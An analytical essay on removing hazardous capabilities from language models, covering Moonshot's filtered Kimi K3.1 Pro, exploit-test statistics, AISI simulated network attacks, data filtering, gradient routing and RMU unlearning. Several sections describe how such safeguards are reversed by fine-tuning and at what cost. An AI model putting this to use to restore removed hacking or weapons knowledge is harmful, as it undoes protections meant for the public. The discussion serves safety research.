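One suggested explanation is that K3 learned from another model whose hacking answers were missing. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, which means training a model on the stronger model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the test results support the accusation. Opus 4.8 answers the hacking requests sent to Fable 5, so a model trained on Fable 5's answers would gain its full skill at ordinary programming but only Opus 4.8's skill at hacking, a pattern that K3's results closely resemble.

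If this happened, K3 would be an accidental experiment in withholding a dangerous skill, but the accusation is unproven. Anthropic has complained publicly of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges aimed at its Claude models. Forkast reports that Moonshot did not respond to questions about distillation or how it trained K3. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last stage of K3's training, although earlier Claude models could have contributed before that.

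A more ordinary explanation is that K3 had not yet had enough reinforcement learning. Opus 4.8 is a good coding model that is very poor at producing finished exploits, and it was not distilled from a filtered source. When Moonshot gave K3 much more post-training, its exploit score more than doubled within about three months, as we would expect if K3 already had the necessary knowledge but too little training on long tasks. K3's scores can be explained without distillation, but they don't rule it out, because a model trained mostly to imitate another model's answers might also improve a lot with reinforcement learning.

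### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" that used much more computing power for post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects at once. The company reports gains in every subject.

Moonshot reported that the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily as post-training grew, according to the summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The company traced the rise to writing about security in the general mid-training data and to some security tasks in the reinforcement-learning mixture.

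Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. Moonshot may not have intended to, but rewarding a model for solving security tasks still gives it some targeted training. The same could easily happen at other companies. A developer that collects programming exercises for hundreds of subjects will pick up security exercises unless it checks for them and removes them, and may then sincerely describe the resulting skill as a side effect.

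Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed the security material from both sources but kept ordinary tasks in writing and debugging software. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, a report published on a Russian security news site, adds that Moonshot did not intend to remove all of the model's skill at analysing flaws, because it wants organisations to be able to check their own code. The removal was therefore moderate by design, so it may not show how far a more determined developer could have lowered the score.

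This policy is stricter than the one Anthropic describes for Opus 5, because Moonshot also removed text from which the model could have learned about security. But Moonshot removed nothing from K3's original pretraining, which was already finished.

### Results on the exploit test

Moonshot trained two versions of K3.1 Pro in the same way, except that only one was trained on the security material, and gave both an internal test called xdev-bench-hard. The tasks use recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has to write an exploit that can run arbitrary code with the software's defences switched on, then retrieve a secret string to prove that the exploit works. It has three attempts at each task and no strict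 limit on time or output length.

The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks. The version trained without it, which Moonshot released, solved 81.0%, and K3 had solved 33.3%. Moonshot concludes that general skill at coding, debugging and long sequences of actions carries over to hacking even when the developer stops training for it.

The large improvement over K3 supports that conclusion, with some qualifications. The released model still had everything K3 had learned about security in pretraining, and Moonshot's filter presumably missed some of the material it was meant to catch. General practice made a model with some knowledge of security far better at using it. The comparison doesn't show whether practice could do the same for a model that had never read about security.

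How much the removal achieved depends partly on the scale. In percentage points, the score would have risen by 57.2 from K3 to the unfiltered version, and removal took away 9.5 of those, about 17%. But a percentage score can't go above 100, so the points get harder to earn near the top. Going from 50% to 60% means solving a fifth of the tasks that were still unsolved. Going from 90% to 100% means solving all of them. Statisticians often allow for this by using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

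$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

K3 solved one task for every two it failed. The released model solved 4.25 for every failure and the unfiltered version solved 9.5, so removing the security data cut the ratio by more than half. On the log-odds scale, removal undid about 27% of the rise from K3 to the unfiltered version. That is a substantial loss, since a drop of the same size on that scale would take a model from solving 50% of tasks to solving 31%.

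Allowing three attempts per task also makes the versions look more alike, because a model that fails once can try again. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the single-attempt success rate $q$ could be calculated from the reported score $p$ as $q = 1-(1-p)^{1/3}$.

| Measure | K3 | K3.1 Pro, released | K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | Share of rise undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
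| Solved within three attempts | 33.3% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 17% |
| Single attempt (estimate) | 13% | 42% | 54% | 28% |
| Log-odds of the reported score | −0.69 | 1.45 | 2.25 | 27% |

The middle row is only a rough guide because real tasks vary in difficulty. The first row is the most relevant to an attacker who can retry freely against a given list of targets. The other two are more useful for judging how much skill the security material contributed.

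### How many tasks were there?

The analysis above treats the scores as exact, but they probably come from very few tasks. Constantin gives a fourth score from the same test, 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek. All four scores are multiples of 1/21, rounded to one decimal place: 7 out of 21 is 33.3%, 17 is 81.0%, 18 is 85.7% and 19 is 90.5%. If the test has fewer than 200 tasks, only a multiple of 21 could produce all four scores. The test therefore most likely has 21 tasks, though 42 or 63 would also fit. This is an inference from the rounding, and it would be wrong if, for example, Moonshot had averaged the scores over several runs.

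If there were 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differed by two. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the removal had no effect. Between them, the two versions failed 6 times in 42. Chance would divide those failures evenly, three each, about a third of the time, and any other division gives a gap of at least two tasks:

$$p = 1 - \frac{\binom{21}{3}^2}{\binom{42}{6}} \approx 0.66$$

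Even if the security material made no difference, a gap of two tasks or more would appear about 66% of the time. With 42 tasks, a gap of at least the same 9.5 points would appear about 35% of the time. The test would need well over a hundred tasks for a 9.5-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

Fisher's test treats the two sets of results as independent, although both versions presumably faced the same tasks. A paired test would account for this, but the difference still wouldn't be statistically significant. Even if the released model failed two tasks that the unfiltered one solved, and solved none that the unfiltered one failed, the p-value would be 0.5.

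The best guess is still that removing the security data lowered performance. It would be surprising if practice at a task made no difference to performance on it, and training on simulated security challenges clearly helped the smaller models in *Cyber-Zero*. But the size of the loss is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the effect runs roughly from a gain of 13 points to a loss of 32, so the true effect could also be much larger than the reported one, and the data don't justify figures as precise as 17% or 27%.

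The evidence for an improvement from K3 to the released model is much stronger. On the same assumption, the score rose from 7 tasks to 17, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 times.

The unfiltered version may also have scored close to the highest achievable score on the test. If the two tasks it failed were broken or nearly impossible, harder tasks might have shown a wider gap between the versions. Testing both on ExploitBench, where K3 had plenty of room to improve, would have been more informative.

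### What the comparison leaves out

The biggest omission is whether removing the security data made the model worse at other tasks. Moonshot says that it preserved the model's performance at ordinary programming, and the released version does score well. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it got 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects, it got 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. But Moonshot has not published the unfiltered version's scores on these tests, although it had both models and could have compared them. The unfiltered version might also have got 61% on the long projects, or it might have got 64%. As with Opus 5, the improvement over the previous model doesn't show whether leaving material out made the new one worse overall.

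Moonshot also hasn't published any attempt to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning. Outsiders have been able to try since early November, when the weights appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Antipov points out that nobody knows how hard it would be to recover what Moonshot removed. If the whole effect is two tasks in 21, there may not be much to recover. Anyone with the equipment to train such a large model might also teach it more than the unfiltered version knew.

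The third gap is pretraining. A stricter experiment would remove the security writing from K3's original data, then repeat both the pretraining and the larger post-training. This would show whether general practice still produces a strong hacker when the model lacks basic security knowledge, but it would be extremely expensive for a model of this size.

Even in the two stages it filtered, Moonshot removed the writing and the practice tasks together, so we can't tell from the scores which mattered more. Moonshot also trained each version only once. Reinforcement learning can give somewhat different results when repeated with the same data, which adds to the chance variation from the small number of tasks.

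### Attacks on three simulated networks

In December, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an independent test of the released model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach Claude Mythos 5's level on the institute's new simulated networks. Faisal (2026) gives the details in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

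K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on "Doing Life", the company network with basic security measures, in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 2. No model had completed it when the institute tested Opus 5 in the summer. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no password and only a vulnerable website to attack. K3.1 Pro completed this version once in 10 attempts. Mythos 5 never did, but it came within two steps of the end and did about as well as K3.1 Pro on average. Each model also made 12 attempts at "Zero Energy", a better-protected network in which the institute had not planted any route to the goal, and neither completed it.

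With so few attempts, the test could not have detected a modest difference between the models. But K3 had been far behind the best American models on an easier network in July, and its successor matched one of them even though Moonshot had removed the security material from its training data. In July, the AI Security Institute had estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, and cautioned that they might not reproduce the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. K3.1 Pro appears to have reproduced them, about four and a half months after Mythos 5.

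This doesn't contradict Moonshot's finding that removal reduced exploit skill, because the institute did not test exploit development. Opus 5 had shown that a model can keep up on these networks while lagging at exploits, because the attacks depend more on system administration and persistence, which ordinary coding tasks also train. Removing material about exploits may do very little against an attacker who mainly needs help getting around a badly maintained network. The institute would have needed access to the unfiltered version as well to measure the effect of removal on this kind of attack.

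### Moonshot's release rule

Moonshot defends the release by saying that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to Maier, the company applied this rule by checking that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

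One argument for such a rule is that a model weaker than those already in use should add less danger than one that surpasses them, and defenders have had some time to prepare. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, since many organisations can't or won't send their code to an outside company and have old software that seldom gets a security review. The AI Security Institute agrees that private hosting is a real benefit of open weights.

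The rule also explains why losing 9.5 points might have been an advantage. On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered version would have scored above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, while the released version scores below it. If the test had 21 tasks, however, each version differs from V4.1-Flash by one task, which is far too little to establish which model is better.

A more serious problem is that the rule compares what models can do but ignores who can use them. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5's hacking ability, whereas K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the institute's tasks, and each successful attack on the harder version of "Doing Life" cost about $42 in usage fees. Three months of public availability therefore means little if the public never had access to the dangerous capability, and a model months behind the frontier can still be the first of its level that anybody can use for an attack.

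The decision is also irreversible. As AsiaOne notes, once the files have spread, the developer can do much less to restrict access, monitor use or update the safeguards. Anthropic can change Fable 5's classifiers if someone finds a way past them, but Moonshot can't recall K3.1 Pro. Maier objects that outsiders could not check the claim the rule depends on, because Moonshot made the comparison on its own private test. The institute's results now give that claim some support, though only on network attacks, where K3.1 Pro was level with a model from June and not ahead of the newest ones.

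A relative rule also has no upper limit. By 1 December, two of OpenAI's closed models had solved "Zero Energy" in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Once those models have been public for three months, Moonshot's rule would let the company publish weights that nearly match them.

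## Experiments that withhold data during pretraining

Moonshot could not remove security text from K3's pretraining data because pretraining was already over. To find out what a model can do when it has been trained on almost nothing about a subject, researchers have to pretrain a new model without that material. Several groups have done this, mostly leaving out biology or medicine, with models at least 400 times smaller than K3.

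### How filtering works

The developer first defines the forget domain and its boundaries. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted a model that was bad at medicine but still good at biology. They counted virology, but not biochemistry, as medicine, though another team could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere.

A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for anyone to read. People or a strong AI model therefore label a small sample, which the developer uses to train a classifier. This is a small model that takes little compute to run and scores how likely each document is to belong to the forget domain. The developer then drops every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

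To measure the effect of removing data, researchers train two models of the same design, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus. They replace the removed text with other documents or repeat some of the remaining text, so that both models train on the same amount. Otherwise the filtered model might do worse simply because it trained on less text.

Where to set the threshold depends on the classifier's recall and precision. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 98% recall and 44% precision for a classifier of hazardous biology. Suppose a filter with those figures is applied to a corpus of a million documents, 10,000 of them hazardous. It would remove 9,800 hazardous documents and about 12,500 harmless ones. A stricter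 threshold for removal might give 80% recall and 90% precision. The filter would then remove only about 900 harmless documents, but it would miss 2,000 hazardous ones instead of 200. A threshold that makes the model safer therefore also makes it less knowledgeable, and only a better classifier improves both.

A classifier that looks good on a test can still make a bad filter. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of recognising text that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They scored most of them by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

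$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Chen and colleagues tested filters on documents written by AI models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, scored highest, at 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on examples, which scored 0.94. They also tried having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check what the small model flagged. The model they trained on data filtered this way was slightly better at weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test misled them because the AI-written documents in it differ from real web pages.

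The small classifier worked on its own. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, the filtered model scored 30.8% and the unfiltered one 33.7%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The filtered model was not significantly worse at prose, programming or general knowledge. A more aggressive filter hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology first. The result shows that a filter can be selective. But the unfiltered model's low score means it knew very little about the subject to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering would affect a model capable enough to be dangerous.

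### Removing hazardous biology from a larger model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used larger models and tried much harder to undo the effects of filtering. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For the last 50 billion tokens, a stage that other developers call mid-training, they used a selected mixture with extra instructional and specialist text.

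The filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched the corpus for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. More than 90% of the documents in the corpus passed this check. A trained classifier could then check the rest and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

The filter had a strong and a weak version. The strong version removed every document that the word search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the last stage. The weak version was identical in the main stage, but in the last stage it used the classifier to keep flagged documents that were classified as harmless, and removed 4.96%.

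A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio, the usual test for this subject, by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which they measured the probability the model gave each answer separately so that it could not compare the options for clues.

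The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice test, though not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its processing of hazardous text. Outside biology, the filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

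The filtered models lacked the facts but could still use them when the prompt supplied them. In another test of 1,000 questions, O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant scientific paper in the prompt, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

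O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models falsehoods. They had Claude change the facts in the hazardous documents, then mixed the altered documents into the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary of biology to exploit clues in the questions. If so, these tests partly measure familiarity with a subject, which a model can pick up from text that contains none of the dangerous facts.

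### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole article. One of the texts that Rathi and Radford labelled is about growing vegetables in water and briefly mentions bacteria that cause food poisoning. A document filter would have to either lose the gardening content or leave some medical content in the training data. They therefore filtered individual tokens. In the mild version, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but is not trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaces those tokens, so the model does not receive them at all.

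Withholding individual tokens requires a label for every token. The researchers got these labels using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often describe, such as references to health. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. Neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated one, so that a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" would be withheld and not just its last word. The autoencoder was too slow to run on the entire corpus, so the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate its labels.

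They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For the 521-million-parameter models, they varied the filter's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When both methods reduced performance in medicine by the same amount, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did.

Their headline result is that token filtering slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold in the largest model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. This does not mean that the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. Let $C$ be the computing power used to train the filtered model and $\ell$ its prediction error on medical text. Some smaller amount, $C_0(\ell)$, would have been enough for an unfiltered model to reach the same error. The slowdown is the ratio of the two:

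$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(\ell)}$$

Training compute rises with the square of the parameter count if the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, as is usual. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 20 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the 7,000-fold figure probably comes from extrapolating the measured curve, and its exact size deserves little weight.

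Error also falls slowly as computing power grows, so a large slowdown can reflect a much smaller difference in error. If each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by 10%, a 30-fold slowdown would mean 17% more error, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean 50% more.

Other tests confirmed the loss. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored at about chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. The models also answered common health questions in their own words, and one token-filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. An AI judge rated the token-filtered models at most about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered one on these questions.

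Removing a subject from the training data could leave a model unable to recognise questions about it that it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. By contrast, the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The researchers think the token-filtered model only has to detect words it was never trained on.

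Mistakes in the labels are a more serious problem. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, the first few errors did the most harm. Lowering the threshold for removing text compensated, because the filter then removed nearly everything dangerous, and a larger model could relearn the harmless subjects that were also cut from what was left. But the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

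### Confining a subject to removable parts

Another way to deal with mislabelled documents is to let the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in a part of the network that the developer can delete. Cloud and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name gradient routing. Shilov and colleagues' improved version reserves a small share of the neurons in each layer for the unwanted subject. Training on documents labelled as belonging to that subject changes only the reserved neurons. During training on clearly harmless documents, those neurons are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other documents train the whole network normally. At the end, the developer deletes the reserved neurons by setting them to zero.

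Unlabelled hazardous documents teach the rest of the network little. Once the reserved neurons have begun to specialise, the model relies mainly on them to process similar text, and further training mainly strengthens them. Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of the Spanish text unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After they deleted the reserved neurons, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. This leakage into the rest of the network was smaller in the larger models they tried, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

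They also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. One document filter dropped only articles labelled as biology, which left a good deal of biology in the articles on medicine and chemistry. A broader filter dropped those articles too. Gradient routing made the model worse at biology than either filter did, and it preserved more medicine and chemistry than the broader filter. However, the model needed 5% or 6% more computing power to reach the same performance on everything else.

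In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of four subjects its own removable module. A developer could then train one model and offer the virology module to a vaccine laboratory but not to the public. With filtering, each combination of subjects would need its own training run. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering when all the labels were right, and much better when half of them were missing. With half the labels missing, the filtered model predicted the withheld subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while the modular model predicted them only as well as one that had completed 60%.

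*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the same principle to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components for each token. The method moves hazardous knowledge into components that the developer can remove.

### How much fine-tuning undoes the removal

For an open-weight model, the removal has to survive attempts to reverse it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the kind of documents the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by circuit breaking, one such safeguard. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to make circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not change what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

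But 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that such an attack would cost less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training text would be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Such text is probably easier to get for hacking, because descriptions of past attacks are plentiful and an attacker can also generate exercises that a computer marks automatically.

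The other experiments measured how many tokens of fine-tuning a model needed to predict text on the missing subject as well as an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representation of a subject. In their largest models, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, the mild form of token filtering 3 times as many, and the strict form 13 times as many. As models grew, every method took less fine-tuning to undo relative to the computing power used for pretraining, and this amount fell fastest for RMU.

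Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, this made the removal 20 times as hard to undo as filtering alone. General text prediction barely changed, though the model lost somewhat more knowledge of biology.

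The absolute numbers differ enormously between studies:

| Missing subject and model size | Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, 254 million | RMU | 13 million |
| Biology, 254 million | Broad document filter | 92 million |
| Biology, 254 million | Gradient routing | 92 million |
| Medicine, 1 billion | Document filter | 0.10 million |
| Medicine, 1 billion | Token filter | 0.23 million |
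| Medicine, 1 billion | Document filter with reverse steps | 2.09 million |

The biology rows come from Shilov and colleagues and the medicine rows from Glarou and Jaggi. A document filter for medicine that takes 100,000 tokens to undo, roughly the length of a novel, offers almost no protection by this measure. But the model presumably didn't learn medicine from so little text. Much of the quick recovery may have come from learning how scientific papers are written, because the model had trained on educational web pages and was tested on predicting papers. The biology model had trained on Wikipedia and was tested on Wikipedia, so it already knew the style and had to learn the subject. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the settings that would restore each model fastest, as a competent attacker would.

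Maiwald and colleagues avoid the problem of writing style because their models learn from protein sequences instead of human language. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Performance fell on viral proteins but hardly changed on others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80, for the largest model.

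In these models, the share of the original training needed for recovery rose with size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it fell. This may be because Maiwald and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of data, while in the medical experiments larger models also trained on more text, so each token of fine-tuning was a smaller share of the total. Neither trend shows that someone with the right data and enough hardware for fine-tuning would need a lot of compute to restore a frontier model.

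### From facts to reasoning

These experiments show that filtering works well when the unwanted ability consists mostly of facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. They contrast this with general tendencies such as toxicity, where other researchers found that filtering sometimes made models less robust. Hacking fits neither description well, because it requires some precise knowledge but also many procedures that a model can learn from ordinary programming. The models that Ruis and colleagues studied similarly learned to calculate slopes from scattered formulas and code.

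A filter that selects by topic will miss documents like those. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies text about medical knowledge, while an ideal filter would remove whatever text improves the unwanted ability. In medicine, the two kinds of text seem to overlap enough for the filter to work. For hacking, the developer could widen the filter's definition to include guides to tracking down memory errors, but its precision would then fall sharply, because almost everyone who uses those guides is repairing software.

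This also complicates the finding, reported by Casper and colleagues and in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that filtering works better on a whole field than on a narrow topic. A developer could cut out virology while leaving most of science in place, but the corresponding field for hacking would include much of programming.

Roland and colleagues withheld cybersecurity text, which consisted of 40 million tokens of academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. The model kept 2.4 billion tokens of code. They tested how well it predicted further papers of the same kind, not whether it could find a flaw or carry out an attack. In an example they give, removing the subject made the model worse at predicting words such as "attack" and "misclassify" in a sentence about attacks that make a model misclassify its inputs, but hardly affected its predictions of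 the ordinary words around them. A model could lose this technical vocabulary and the associated facts and still be able to work out why a program crashes.

They also withheld the programming language Lisp, which is closer to a skill. But again they measured only text prediction, and a model that predicts Lisp text poorly might still solve a programming problem if given a page of Lisp examples. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible by any method when an unwanted ability overlaps substantially with wanted ones.

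The small size of the models similarly limits the evidence. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored only slightly above 50% on the standard biology test, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Models this weak cannot carry out long tasks, with or without the knowledge that was filtered out. These experiments therefore would not have shown whether a strong reasoner could reconstruct what the filter removed.

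The trend with model size looks encouraging at first. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering reduced ability in the forget domain more for larger models, when each was compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge, which filtering can remove.

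But a filtered model can keep improving even as the gap grows. Among the protein models, going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins, even when the training data contained no viral proteins. The filtered models gained 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, though the margin of error was wide (13% to 60%). For a developer worried about an absolute level of danger, this kind of filtering delays the problem. If developers increased their computing power fivefold each year, a constant 30-fold slowdown would delay it by about two years, and a 7,000-fold slowdown by about five and a half. A slowdown that grew with model size would delay it longer.

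Rathi and Radford also think the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful it finds with a search tool.

Post-training could matter more than size. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no instruction training, and the largest ones that Rathi and Radford built had only enough to answer questions and chat. Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether later training would preserve or erode the separation. None of these experiments put a filtered model through long reinforcement learning on programming. That kind of training made Kimi K3.1 Pro much better at exploits than K3, even after Moonshot had removed the security tasks.

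## Experiments that remove a capability after training

A developer who filters data has to decide what is dangerous before seeing the finished model. With unlearning, the developer can wait until tests reveal a dangerous ability, and the process usually costs far less than a new pretraining run. In principle, Moonshot could have used it to remove what K3 learned about security in pretraining. But most unlearning is easy to reverse. Both Shilov et al. and Rathi and Radford found that filtering took more fine-tuning to undo than RMU, the best-known unlearning method.

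### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) and a test to measure its success, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would spread it, so the experts who wrote the test asked about related material, such as research that someone would need to understand first. A model that does badly on the test probably can't help much with an attack, but Li and colleagues caution that a model that does well isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a plan.

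When a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU retrains the model so that these numbers become useless on hazardous text and stay the same on everything else. Let $M(t)$ be the activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model being changed, and $M_0(t)$ the activations at the same layer of the original model. For a document $x$ with $L_x$ tokens, drawn from the forget set (examples of what the model should lose), the first part of the objective is

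$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go. Training makes this term small by pushing the activations for every token of hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, which leaves later layers with little useful information.

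A model could satisfy that term by scrambling everything, so the second part uses documents from a retain set, which represents what the model should keep:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M(t) - M_0(t)\rVert^2\right].$$

RMU minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. The retain term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, grows as the activations on harmless text move away from their original values, so a larger $\alpha$ protects general ability but weakens forgetting.

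Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models that were strong for their size in early 2024. Guessing gives 25% on all the tests below, and MMLU is a general exam covering 57 subjects:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

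This looked like nearly complete removal with a loss of a point or two in general ability, and the three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B did much worse. But the MMLU average doesn't show that scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the forget sets. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a 30-point drop in two of them would lower the average by only about one point.

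The damage comes partly from the choice of retain set. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts on biology and computing to use as the retain set, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because text too close to the forget set could reteach the model what it was supposed to lose. The Wikipedia articles did not train the model to keep ordinary virology while losing the dangerous part.

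The very low biology scores are also a little suspicious. O'Brien and colleagues noted that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model that knew no hazardous biology but could still read the options might therefore do better than 31%. RMU seems to stop the model from processing the question properly rather than leave it ignorant of the answer. It also changes only three layers, so whatever the other layers store is still there. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU might obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

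### Was the knowledge gone?

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They relied mainly on methods that could teach the model little or nothing about the subject. If its score on hazardous biology questions rises after such methods are used, the knowledge must have been in the model already.

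They compared RMU with a second unlearning method, NPO, which trains the model to make hazardous answers less likely, and with ordinary refusal training on the same subject. One of their tests was to fine-tune each model on ten harmless examples:

| Treatment | Hazardous biology | Hazardous biology after fine-tuning on harmless examples | MMLU before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | – | 58.1 |
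| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 57.1 |
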